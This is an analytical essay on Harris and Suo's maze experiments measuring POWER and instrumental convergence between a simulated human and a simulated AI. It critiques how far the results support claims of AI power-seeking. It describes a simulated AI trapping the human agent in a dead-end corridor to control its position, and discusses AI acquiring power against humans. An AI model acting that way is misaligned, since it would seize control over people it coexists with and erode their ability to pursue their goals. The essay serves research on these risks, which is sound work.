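# Harris's maze experiments on instrumental convergence: environment size, planning horizon and physical blocking

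## What POWER measures and how the planning horizon changes it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same intermediate goals useful. Money and contacts help a person whether they want to become a janitor or the President of the United States. Likewise, staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an AI system achieve almost any objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a well-known statement of the thesis in 2012. It worries people who work on AI safety because it suggests that an AI could come into conflict with humans over intermediate goals, even if its final goals had nothing to do with theirs.

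In October 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published three posts that investigate this worry experimentally. The series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, examines whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with them by default. "By default" means that nobody has tried to align the AI's goals with the human's, so the two sets of goals are unrelated. In the third post, *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and Simon Suo put a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze and measured whether positions that are good for one are bad for the other.

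That requires a number for how good a position is to an agent whose goal is unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined one and called it POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. They wanted to clarify a dispute between people who expected capable AI agents to seek power and people who suspected that this fear came from attributing human drives to machines. The dispute is still open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the thesis that they will seek power, but doubts that it has much predictive value, since an agent's options cannot always be ranked by the power they bring. POWER does give a complete ranking of states, because it assigns each one a number, but someone must first choose which goals to average over and how to weight them.

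### States, rewards and the discount factor

Turner and colleagues define POWER for a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models a world as states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, and an agent in that world collects rewards. In a maze with one agent, the states are the open cells. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and the move always succeeds.

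A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. In Harris's experiments, the reward function represents the agent's final goal. For example, if one cell has a reward of 0.98 and all the others have less, the goal amounts to reaching that cell and staying there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

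"As much as possible" depends on how the agent weighs the present against the future. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.01, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth as much as the same reward one step away. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away still counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The discount factor therefore sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent effectively looks. "Short-sighted" means a γ near 0, and "far-sighted" means a γ near 1.

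### The definition

Harris introduces the idea with an agent that knows it will have a goal later but does not yet know which. A good place for such an agent to wait is one from which it could do well under many different goals. Turner and colleagues express this as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where s is the state, R is a reward function, and E stands for the average over all the reward functions under consideration.

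V\*(s, γ), the optimal value of the state, is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the best policy for the reward function R. The agent gets the best policy for each goal before the values are averaged. If it instead followed one fixed route regardless of its goal, with every cell's reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the same calculation would give 1/2 for every starting cell. Any POWER above 1/2 therefore comes from the agent's ability to fit its route to its goal.

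The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. Otherwise, a high-reward starting cell would raise the score without giving the agent any control over the future.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes scores comparable across horizons. If an agent sits forever on a cell worth 1, its discounted total, leaving out the present step, is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This total is 99 when γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 when γ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying it by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1 in every case. POWER is thus a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards. The next step has weight 1 − γ, and each later step has γ times the weight of the step before it.

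Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for some small cases with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ. If the agent can choose between staying put and moving to one other state where it can remain, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. If it can still stay put but must return immediately after moving, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent towards 7/12 for a very far-sighted one. The agent can collect the second state's reward only every other step, which lowers POWER more the further ahead it looks.

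To compute POWER in the mazes, Harris drew many reward functions at random, with each state's reward independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Harris then found the optimal policy for each function using value iteration, a standard algorithm that updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. Averaging so evenly over possible goals is open to objection, but it makes the short-sighted case simple enough to work out by hand.

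### Short-sighted agents and local exits

As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts, and POWER reduces to the expected reward of the best cell within one step. Let n be the number of cells within one step, including the agent's current cell. Each cell's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance that one reward falls below x is x, and the chance that all n do is xⁿ. The highest of the n rewards therefore averages n/(n + 1).

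| Position | Cells within one step (n) | POWER as γ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Corridor | 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Four-way crossing | 5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 |

Each extra exit adds less POWER than the one before. Turning a dead end into a corridor adds 0.083, while giving a three-way junction a fourth exit adds only 0.033.

Harris's first example is an empty three-by-three grid, where the centre cell has the highest POWER. An agent in the centre can reach five cells within one step and every cell within two. An agent in a corner can reach only three cells within one step and needs four steps to reach the opposite corner.

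The main example is a maze on a seven-by-seven grid with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, everything beyond the next step can shift a cell's POWER by at most 0.01, so the table should hold almost exactly. The results match it: POWER is highest at junctions, intermediate in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Cells of the same kind have roughly the same POWER wherever they are in the maze.

The arithmetic behind the table has a precedent in computer chess, and Harris credits a comment by David Xu about that precedent with inspiring the project. A traditional chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play quickly became stronger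 as it looked further ahead, even though the scores still contained no information about chess.

The explanation is mobility, the number of legal moves open to a player. A move that leads to many possible positions gets many random draws, and the best of many draws tends to be higher than the best of a few. The program therefore tends to choose moves that lead to positions with more legal moves, which happen to be better positions in real chess. Levene and Fenner later studied the effect theoretically in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. Xu interpreted it as a case of instrumental convergence, since having more legal moves is useful for almost any aim in the game. Xu also gave the example of suicide chess, in which a player wins by forcing the opponent to deliver checkmate. The first half of a game still looks much like ordinary chess.

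### Far-sighted agents and the centre of the maze

Harris compares two three-way junctions in the maze. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom-right cell. The other is nearer the centre, and every cell is within 7 steps of it. Both have four cells within one step, so both score about 4/5 for a short-sighted agent.

A far-sighted agent can travel to the best cell in the whole maze and stay there, so its starting position matters mainly because it determines how long the journey takes. At γ = 0.99, the steps before arrival carry about 6% of the total weight on a 7-step journey and about 9% on a 10-step journey. At γ = 0.01, the first step carries 99% of the weight, so a distant cell is worth almost nothing to the agent, however high its reward.

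The heat map for a far-sighted agent has its highest POWER values in a small group of cells near the middle of the maze, whereas the map for a short-sighted agent has high values at junctions throughout the maze. Harris also computed the map for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99. As the discount factor increases, the short-sighted pattern gradually changes into the far-sighted one.

The same thing happens on a larger and more irregular grid, 20 cells across with 220 open cells, laid out to resemble a robot's face. The map mainly reflects local features when the agent is short-sighted and longer distances when it is far-sighted. Harris calls the effect robustly reproducible, but describes the evidence that it holds at every scale and across environments as "anecdotal". What counts as far-sighted depends on the size of the environment. At γ = 0.9, the weight falls on average 10 steps ahead.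 Every cell in the small maze is less than 10 steps from the more central of its two junctions, but 10 steps is only half the width of the larger grid.

### What "concentration" means

Harris describes the far-sighted pattern as POWER concentrating in fewer states. According to a footnote in the first post, this refers to relative POWER at a given horizon. In absolute terms, every cell in the maze gains POWER as the horizon lengthens. Because travel time no longer matters in the limit, all cells approach the same score of 31/32 (about 0.97), the expected best of 31 draws.

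(The footnote goes further and says that absolute POWER always rises with the horizon. That is right for a maze in which the agent can stand still anywhere, but the state with the forced return, where POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12, shows that it is not a general law.)

Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5 that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound determines how flat the POWER landscape must be for a far-sighted agent.

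The proof compares a state s with a neighbouring state s′ that has lower POWER. An agent in s′ can always step to s and continue from there. At worst, it collects no reward on that step, which has weight 1 − γ, and then receives the POWER of s with weight γ. So the POWER of s′ is at least γ times the POWER of s, and the gap between them is at most (1 − γ) times the POWER of s. If no reward exceeds 1, POWER cannot exceed 1 either, so the gap is at most 1 − γ.

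At γ = 0.99, this caps the difference in POWER at 0.01 between neighbouring cells and at 0.1 between cells ten steps apart, and the real differences may be smaller. For a very short-sighted agent, the gap between a dead end and the corridor cell next to it is 0.083.

The colours on the heat maps don't show this, because each map has its own scale. Yellow marks the map's highest value and dark blue its lowest, whether the range is wide or narrow. A bright centre on a far-sighted map marks where POWER is highest, but readers need the numbers printed in the cells to see how much higher it is.

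Harris took the concentration as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete. If the most useful positions for them are few, and are the same for most goals, several agents might end up contesting those positions. The hint is reasonable but weaker than the maps make it look. Without the normalization, the gap between neighbouring cells is at most 0.99 at γ = 0.99. An agent that starts one cell away from the best spot therefore loses, over its whole future, no more than one step's worth of the highest possible reward.

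A state's high POWER also does not guarantee that most agents will head for it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The first state keeps three final outcomes open and the second only two of those three, but an agent whose goal is one of those two reaches it sooner through the second state.

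Harris drew no firm conclusion about competition from these maps because each contains only one agent. With a second agent, the definition of POWER must account for that agent's behaviour. The 0.01 cap also depends on the agent always being able to step back to the cell it came from, which is no longer guaranteed because the second agent may be standing there.

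## How to measure POWER when a human and an AI share an environment

The single-agent formula for POWER uses V\*, the value of playing optimally. With two agents in the maze, the best policy for one depends on what the other does, so "optimal" has no clear meaning unless the other agent's policy is fixed. Harris decides against using a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given the other's policy, because a game can have several equilibria.

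Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. If one crosses while the other waits, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. This is true whichever driver goes first, so there are two equilibria. Each driver would rather go first, so a driver's POWER would depend on which equilibrium the researcher picked, and the drivers' goals do not determine which one to pick.

### Taking the other players' strategies as given

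Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, had already avoided the problem by measuring a player's POWER against a given list of strategies, whether or not those strategies form an equilibrium.

Their setting is a Bayesian game. Each player receives a private "type", which can stand for the player's goal, from a distribution that everyone knows. All the players then act once, at the same time, and each one's reward depends on their own type and on everybody's actions. If σ is the list of strategies, the POWER of player i is

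POWER(i, σ) = E[ max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) ]

where t is the player's type, a is the player's action, σ₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's strategies, and f is the reward that player i can expect. The maximum is over actions and the average E is over types. POWER is thus how well the player could do, across many possible goals, by choosing the best action for each goal while everyone else carries on as before.

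Stavrianos and Turner prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. This is because a player's best action earns at least as much as the action the player takes. The rewards from actual play add up to c, so the POWER scores must add up to c or more. The two totals are equal only if no player could gain by switching actions, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

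In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. If both players always play rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, no action earns more than 1/2 on average, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1. The total is higher in the first case because each player's mistake is counted twice. It adds to that player's own POWER, because they could play better, and to the opponent's, because the opponent could exploit it.

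Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, found it odd that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the effect is real, since better players leave fewer mistakes to exploit. The result is mostly unsurprising because each player's score assumes that only that player changes strategy. If two players always play rock, for example, each could win every round by switching to paper, but only if the other kept playing rock.

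Stavrianos and Turner generalize the theorem into an idea they call power-scarcity, which is that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. They proved this only for constant-sum games and conjectured that it holds more widely. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, describes a broader relationship between how aligned the players are and how scarce POWER is, with constant-sum games at one end and games with identical rewards at the other.

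This approach covers only games that last a single move, whereas an agent in a maze makes many. It also requires someone to supply the other players' strategies. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, pointed out that the definition shifts the difficulty to working out what those players will do.

### Training the human first and the AI second

Harris gets the strategies from an assumption about who learns when. The simulated human, Agent H, learns first, in a world where the AI does not yet do anything purposeful. The simulated AI, Agent A, learns second, against a human who has stopped learning. The procedure has five steps:

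1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for Agent H and R_A for Agent A, from a joint distribution that sets how the two are related.
2. Give Agent A a seed policy, a fixed behaviour that serves as a placeholder, and find the policy π_H that earns Agent H the most under R_H. The seed policy in these experiments is to pick every available move with equal probability.
3. Freeze π_H.
4. Find the policy π_A that earns Agent A the most under R_A, given that Agent H follows π_H.
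5. Run π_H and π_A together, calculate each agent's discounted future reward from every joint state, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

A joint state is one combination of the two agents' positions. Both agents see it, and they move simultaneously. The two scores for a joint state s are

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s) ]

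where V_H and V_A are the values that the agents get when Agent H follows π_H and Agent A follows π_A. The asterisk on V has gone because Agent H's policy was optimal only against the seed policy. Agent A's policy really is optimal in the world where Harris measures it.

Harris and Suo print the first formula with R_A(s), but a technical appendix to the series has R_H(s) instead. The appendix must be right, since the subtraction is meant to remove Agent H's own starting reward. The error doesn't change the expected scores in these experiments, because both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so subtracting either one takes off 1/2 on average.

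Agent H is "frozen" in the sense that it never revises its expectation that Agent A will move at random. It can still move and respond to Agent A's position, because its policy picks a move for every joint state.

The order of training removes the ambiguity about equilibria, because each agent optimizes against one known opponent, but it also makes the AI dominant by construction. Harris justifies this by arguing that electronic computation is so fast that a human's learning would look stationary to a powerful AI, and describes the model as suited to that limiting case and much less to the period before it. The setup also avoids questions about imperfect information, because Agent A knows everything relevant about Agent H's policy, and Agent H never considers that a purposeful Agent A might exist.

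The choice of seed policy is also arbitrary. Harris and Suo found in early tests, whose data they did not publish, that it affected the results "fairly strongly". Deterministic seed policies tended to leave Agent H more vulnerable to Agent A than random ones did.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures human power across a wide variety of possible goals, as POWER does, but it also allows for humans' bounded rationality and for social norms. It has the AI maximize human power, whereas Agent A in Harris's experiments pursues only its own reward and affects Agent H's POWER only as a by-product.

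### Comparing goals with POWER

Harris summarizes the relationship between the agents with two correlations. The reward correlation, β, compares their final goals. It is 1 if the two reward functions are always identical and 0 if they are independent. The POWER correlation, α, compares the two agents' POWER across all joint states. If α is negative, states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

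An alignment plot shows α by drawing each joint state as a point, with Agent H's POWER on one axis and Agent A's on the other. If the points slope downwards, α is negative. Every joint state counts equally, however rarely the agents would visit it.

Harris calls β a crude measure of alignment, because two agents' rewards could match well overall while Agent A's highest rewards fell on Agent H's lowest. Agent A would then head for the states that are worst for Agent H, despite the high correlation. Turner has a more basic objection, which is to equating rewards with goals. In a note on Turner's copy of the Bayesian-game post, Turner calls this a misconception about how AI works, because reward in training often acts more like a learning rate for each piece of data than like something the system aims at. The objection matters little inside the grid, where an algorithm directly computes the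 best policy for each reward function, but it becomes relevant when someone applies the results to trained systems.

The first two-agent experiment uses an empty three-by-three grid. The two agents can occupy the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

When the agents have identical goals, α is 1 because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment and so have the same POWER in every state. Agent H's POWER is 0.9139 when it is in the centre and Agent A is in a corner, but 0.9206 when it is in the top-left corner and Agent A is in the centre. Agent H does better when more freedom of movement goes to Agent A, which shares its goal and is better at pursuing it.

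With independent goals, α is about −0.5. Agent H still has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, but its POWER now falls as Agent A's position improves. Agent H therefore has the most POWER when it is in the centre and Agent A is in a corner. Agent A also has the most POWER in the centre, but Agent H's position hardly affects Agent A's POWER. Harris calls a negative α between agents with unrelated goals "instrumental misalignment by default".

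Harris then varied β between the two extremes to see how much alignment would bring α up to 0. The answer was a β of about 0.2. That number depends heavily on how Harris mixed the cases. With probability β, the two agents receive identical reward functions, and otherwise they receive independent ones. POWER is an average over draws, so the POWER of each state is a linear blend:

POWER at β = β · (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) · (POWER with independent goals)

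At β = 0.2, Agent A has exactly the human's goal in one draw out of five and an unrelated goal in the other four. This differs from having a goal that always resembles the human's a little, although both can produce the same correlation. Harris acknowledges that the shape of the curve depends on the mixing scheme, so 0.2 is not a general estimate of how much alignment is enough.

### Why α is negative when neither agent can block the other

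The agents on this grid pass through each other and have no resources to use up. One agent's freedom can still disadvantage the other because of how Harris draws the rewards.

Each agent has a separate random reward for every joint state, not for every cell. Agent H's reward for standing in the centre while Agent A is in the top-left corner is independent of its reward for standing there while Agent A is one cell to the right of that corner. Whenever Agent A moves, it changes Agent H's rewards for all the cells Agent H could go to. Harris and Suo acknowledge in a footnote that the agents interact indirectly in this way even when they cannot block each other.

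When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, and the size of the effect follows from the definitions. Suppose Agent H can reach n cells in one step and Agent A can reach k, counting the cells they are in. Agent H chooses its own next cell, but Agent A's move determines which of k rewards Agent H collects there. Because Agent H trained against an Agent A that moved at random, it values each cell at the mean of the k possible rewards there and goes to the cell with the highest mean.

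Once trained, Agent A chooses its moves according to its own rewards instead of at random. Those rewards are unrelated to Agent H's, so for Agent H the outcome is the same on average as if Agent A moved at random. Agent H's POWER is therefore the expected maximum of n means, each taken over k uniform draws.

Agent A is better off because it knows Agent H's frozen policy, and so knows which cell Agent H is about to enter. That leaves k possible joint states, and Agent A picks the best of them. Its POWER is k/(k + 1), whatever n is. This fits Harris's finding that Agent H's position hardly affects Agent A, which Harris attributes to Agent A's ability to exploit a fixed, predictable policy.

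When n = 2 and Agent A has only one possible move, Agent H picks the better of two single draws and has a POWER of 2/3, while Agent A has 1/2. If Agent A gains a second option, its POWER rises to 2/3 and Agent H's falls to 37/60, or about 0.617. Agent H is now choosing between two means, each of two draws. Means vary less than single draws, so the better of the two is closer to 1/2 on average.

The same thing happens with the numbers of options on the three-by-three grid. The table gives the values for Agent H in a corner, where n = 3.

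| Agent A's position | Agent A's options (k) | Agent A's POWER | Agent H's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.750 | 0.642 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.800 | 0.623 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.833 | 0.610 |

Extending the calculation to all 81 joint states gives an α of about −0.6. Harris's figure of about −0.5 comes from agents that also give some weight to later steps, so the two need not agree exactly. But the reshuffling of rewards is enough by itself to produce a correlation of that size.

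The calculation also suggests why the seed policy matters. Suppose Agent A always makes the same one of its two moves during training. With n = 2, Agent H learns to pick the better of two single rewards and expects a reward of 2/3. The trained Agent A makes that move only half the time, and otherwise Agent H collects a reward it never took into account, worth 1/2 on average. Agent H's POWER is then 7/12, or about 0.583, compared with 0.617 after training against random moves. The difference is in the same direction as the unpublished observation about deterministic seed policies.

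Suppose each agent's reward depended only on its own cell. Neither agent's movements would affect the other, so each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. Across all pairs of positions, each of Agent H's scores would occur once with every one of Agent A's, so the correlation between their scores would be exactly 0, on a grid of any shape and at any discount factor.

Without blocking, then, α can be negative only if at least one agent's rewards depend on where the other agent stands. It is reasonable to model such a dependence, since people care about what others do as well as their own situation. But drawing an independent reward for every joint state makes the dependence extreme, because moving Agent A by one cell changes Agent H's rewards as completely as moving Agent H would. In this setup, agents with independent goals have unrelated preferences about the positions of both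 agents, and each agent controls only its own position.

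## Running the maze with and without physical blocking

On the three-by-three grid, α was negative even though the agents could pass through each other. Harris and Suo repeated the procedure in the seven-by-seven maze from the single-agent experiments to see whether the result would reappear in a larger, more complicated space, and what would change if the agents could block each other.

### The design

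The maze has 31 open cells, and walls fill the other 18. The agents' goals are independent throughout. The experiments differ in how far ahead the agents look and whether they can share a cell.

Both agents have the same discount factor γ, either 0.1 or 0.99. The next step carries 90% of the weight at γ = 0.1 but only 1% at γ = 0.99, where the weight falls on average 100 steps ahead.

In half of the experiments, the two agents can occupy the same cell, so the maze's 31 cells give 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In the other half, a no-overlap rule forbids this, which removes 31 joint states and leaves 930. Under the rule, an agent in a corridor blocks the other from passing, and an agent at a junction blocks every route through it.

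The order of training is the same as before. With the no-overlap rule on, Agent H therefore meets only a randomly moving obstacle while it learns, and never learns to deal with one that stays in its way on purpose.

### Short-sighted agents

Harris and Suo follow two example states, with Agent H in the same cell in both. In the first, Agent A is in the corridor cell immediately to Agent H's left. In the second, Agent A is further away, at a junction.

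When the agents can overlap, Agent H's POWER is 0.680 in the first state and 0.653 in the second. Agent H loses nothing by being next to Agent A, because it can walk through it. But Agent A has more exits at the junction, and Agent H has less POWER when Agent A has more options, as it did on the three-by-three grid.

The short-sighted formula from that grid gives almost the same numbers. If Agent H has four cells within one step, the formula puts its POWER at 0.673 when Agent A has three options and at 0.649 when Agent A has four. That gap of 0.024 is close to the measured gap of 0.027, so the way Agent H's rewards reshuffle whenever Agent A moves can explain nearly all of the difference.

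The rest of the maze follows the same pattern. Agent H has the most POWER when it is at a junction and Agent A is at a dead end. Agent A has the most POWER when it is at a junction, and Agent H's position has little effect on Agent A's POWER. The POWER correlation α is about −0.54.

The no-overlap rule reverses which of the two example states gives Agent H more POWER. In the first state, Agent H can no longer move left, and its POWER drops from 0.680 to 0.640. In the second state, Agent A is too far away to block anything immediately, and Agent H's POWER falls only from 0.653 to 0.651.

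The size of that drop depends on whether Agent A loses an option too. By the same formula, losing one of four cells would lower Agent H's POWER from 0.673 to 0.642 if Agent A still had three options. If Agent A also lost an option, Agent H's POWER would be 0.675, so the block would not reduce it. The measured value of 0.640 therefore suggests that Agent A usually keeps its options, perhaps because it can step into Agent H's cell as Agent H leaves. This is a guess, since Harris and Suo do not explain how the rule treats simultaneous moves, but the penalty for being adjacent may depend on such details.

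Agent A also has less POWER when the two agents are adjacent. Harris and Suo show this in a close-up of the states in which Agent A stands at one junction. Agent H has less POWER in the cells next to that junction than in similar corridor cells elsewhere, and Agent A's POWER is lowest when Agent H is in those neighbouring cells.

States that are bad for both agents raise α from −0.54 to −0.45. These states are a small part of the total. Connecting 31 cells takes at least 30 pairs of neighbours, and each pair gives two joint states, depending on which agent is in which cell. The agents are therefore side by side in at least 60 of the 930 joint states, or about 6%.

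Harris and Suo overstate this result when they summarize it as "stronger instrumental alignment" and write that the agents collaborate to avoid each other. An α of −0.45 is still clearly negative, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so the rule has only made the misalignment milder. Low POWER at a state also does not mean that agents avoid it, since an agent whose highest reward is right beside the other agent will still go there. To show avoidance, Harris and Suo would have had to track where the agents went.

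### Far-sighted agents and the blocked corridor

At γ = 0.99, with overlap allowed, the centre replaces junctions as the best position. Agent H has more POWER when it is near the centre and less when Agent A is. Agent A also has more POWER near the centre, and Agent H's position again has little effect on Agent A's POWER. The POWER correlation is about −0.32, weaker than the −0.54 for short-sighted agents.

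Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Agent A's POWER accounts for about 29% of the variation in Agent H's POWER across joint states when the agents are short-sighted, but only about 10% when they are far-sighted. Since Agent A's POWER depends almost entirely on its own position, the weaker α for far-sighted agents suggests that Agent H's POWER depends relatively more on Agent H's position and less on Agent A's.

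The no-overlap rule lets Agent A trap Agent H in a short dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. Suppose Agent H is in one of two cells inside the corridor and Agent A is two steps from a position that would seal the exit. If Agent A gets there before Agent H leaves, it only has to stand still. Agent H cannot pass through Agent A or push it aside, and Agent H's frozen policy cannot adapt to a permanent obstacle. Agent H can then move only within the closed-off part of the corridor, whatever rewards lie elsewhere in the maze.

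The heat maps show this for both agents. When Agent A is two steps from sealing the corridor, Agent H's POWER is much lower in the two vulnerable cells than elsewhere. Agent A's POWER is highest when Agent H is in those cells.

Agent A gains from sealing the corridor even though the maze contains no resources and Agent A has no interest in whether Agent H succeeds. Its rewards depend on where both agents are, and sealing the corridor gives it some control over Agent H's position as well as its own. Some reward functions give Agent A a high reward when it is at the exit and Agent H is inside, and Agent A can now make that state last. If Agent A's reward depended only on its own cell, trapping Agent H would benefit it little beyond keeping Agent H out of its way.

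A reader asked Harris about a negotiating tactic in which a buyer comes out ahead by giving up options. A seller would accept any price for a used car between $5,000 and $10,000, and the buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000. Harris answered that the maze contains a similar trade-off, because Agent A can trap Agent H only by standing at the mouth of the corridor, which limits Agent A's own options. In this case, Agent A has more POWER when it is able to block and keeps its other options open than when it is actually blocking. That fits with its POWER peaking while it is still two steps away, where it can either seal the corridor or go somewhere else.

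Harris and Suo also noticed that the blocking effect appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor, somewhere above γ = 0.9. Below that, Agent A's POWER was not visibly higher at positions near the corridor. The suddenness surprised them, but they did not publish the data.

POWER changes continuously with γ because it is an average over a continuous range of reward functions, and blocking becomes the best plan for a gradually growing share of them as γ rises. The average could still rise steeply over a narrow range of γ. The change could also look more sudden than it was, because each heat map has its own colour scale. If positions near the corridor gradually overtook the central ones, the brightest spot would move even though no POWER value had changed much. A plot of Agent A's POWER against γ in a few of these states would show which of the two happened.

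With the rule on, α for far-sighted agents falls from −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and Suo attribute the fall to the blocking option, and point to a handful of states in the top left of the alignment plot, where Agent A's POWER is highest and Agent H's is low. This is plausible, since a few extreme points can noticeably shift a correlation. Recalculating α without those states would show how much of the fall the corridor explains, but they do not report doing this.

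### The four correlations together

| Planning horizon | Agents can overlap | No-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The no-overlap rule raises α by 0.09 for short-sighted agents and lowers it by 0.13 for far-sighted ones. Harris and Suo emphasize this contrast.

When agents can block each other, the table gives the same value, −0.45, for far-sighted and short-sighted agents. Blocking increases misalignment for far-sighted agents compared with far-sighted agents that can overlap, which had the mildest misalignment of the four cases. Short-sighted agents that can overlap had the most negative value.

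In the left-hand column, with two agents in the maze and no blocking, the longer horizon weakened the misalignment. This goes against the hint Harris drew from the single-agent maps, that far-sighted agents might compete over a few central cells. One reason may be that agents that can overlap can both be in the centre at once, so they can want the same cells without necessarily being in conflict.

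The clearest effect in the right-hand column is that Agent A gains by controlling the exit from a dead end while Agent H is inside. This requires a corridor that one agent can block, so it would not happen in an open room, however much POWER was concentrated in the middle. Competition over the central cells stands out less, even though it should be easiest to see in this column, where the no-overlap rule prevents the agents from occupying the same cell.

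### How large the differences are

The correlation α does not depend on how large the differences in POWER are. It would stay the same if every difference across the maze shrank to a tenth of its size.

When Agent A moves from the corridor to the junction in the short-sighted example, Agent H loses 0.027 if the agents can overlap and gains 0.011 if the physical blocking rule is on. Both changes are small, since rewards run from 0 to 1.

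For far-sighted agents, Agent A's gain from the blocking option is probably small too. Even without blocking, Agent A can choose which of 31 cells to settle in. If Agent H also settles, Agent A's POWER is close to the single-agent limit of about 0.97, minus some loss for travel time, so blocking can add little. Harris and Suo write that the blocking option has "meaningful instrumental value" for Agent A. The position of the peak on the heat map supports the claim that it has some value, but the α of −0.45 does not measure how much.

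Once Agent H is trapped, it can reach only a few cells, and Agent A chose to hold it there for reasons unrelated to Agent H's goal. The corridor could therefore harm Agent H considerably more than it benefits Agent A.

### What the maze adds about scale

The title of the third post refers to scale, meaning the size of the environment. The maze has almost twelve times as many joint states as the three-by-three grid. α is negative in all four maze experiments, as it was on the smaller grid, so instrumental misalignment by default is not limited to the smaller environment.

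The small grid is an open room and the maze is mostly corridors, so they differ in layout as well as size. Comparing them therefore does not show whether misalignment gets stronger or weaker as environments grow. Harris and Suo report two-agent results only for these two grids, although they say they ran hundreds of experiments.

For very short-sighted agents that can overlap, the formula from the three-by-three grid implies that size alone does not affect α, because only the cells within one step matter. A maze ten times larger with the same proportions of dead ends, corridors and junctions would have the same α. For these agents, any difference in α between the small grid and the maze would come from the layout.

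Maze size could matter more for far-sighted agents, since a larger maze can mean longer journeys. It could also matter more for agents that can block each other, since a larger maze may contain longer corridors to seal or more ways around an obstacle. Separating these effects would require varying size and layout independently over many mazes. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) varied layouts in this way for a related problem. They found that an AI assistant helping one person reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

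## Judging how far the maze results carry

The four correlations from the maze describe states, not behaviour, and the posts report no agent seeking POWER. Each agent followed a policy computed for one known reward function, so it had no incentive to favour positions for their usefulness to other goals.

Public descriptions of the work made stronger claims. In the first post, Harris called the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". The notes for *New Research*, a Towards Data Science podcast episode with Harris as the guest, describe "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI". The host, Jeremie Harris, co-founded Gladstone AI with Edouard Harris.

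Harris and Suo make more modest claims in the third post, where they describe their findings as existence proofs based on "anecdotal examples" and note that they had room for only a small handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. One maze with a negative α shows that agents with unrelated goals can value states in opposite ways, but not how often this happens or whether −0.45 is typical.

The maze results can fairly be called "direct experimental evidence" for one part of the thesis, that the same positions are useful for many goals, but not for the further claim that agents will pursue those positions. The podcast notes also suggest that humans and advanced AI will compete over resources by default, and that preventing this may require extreme precision in design. The maze contains no resources. On the three-by-three grid, α rose to 0 without extreme precision, since Agent A still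 had an unrelated goal in four draws out of five.

Harris described a possible test of power-seeking in reply to a reader who asked about an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Harris expected such an AI to accumulate POWER first and then spend it on paperclips, ending with none. To check this, a researcher could run an agent several times and plot the POWER of each state it visits. (With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER would bottom out at 1/2, the score of a state with no way out.)

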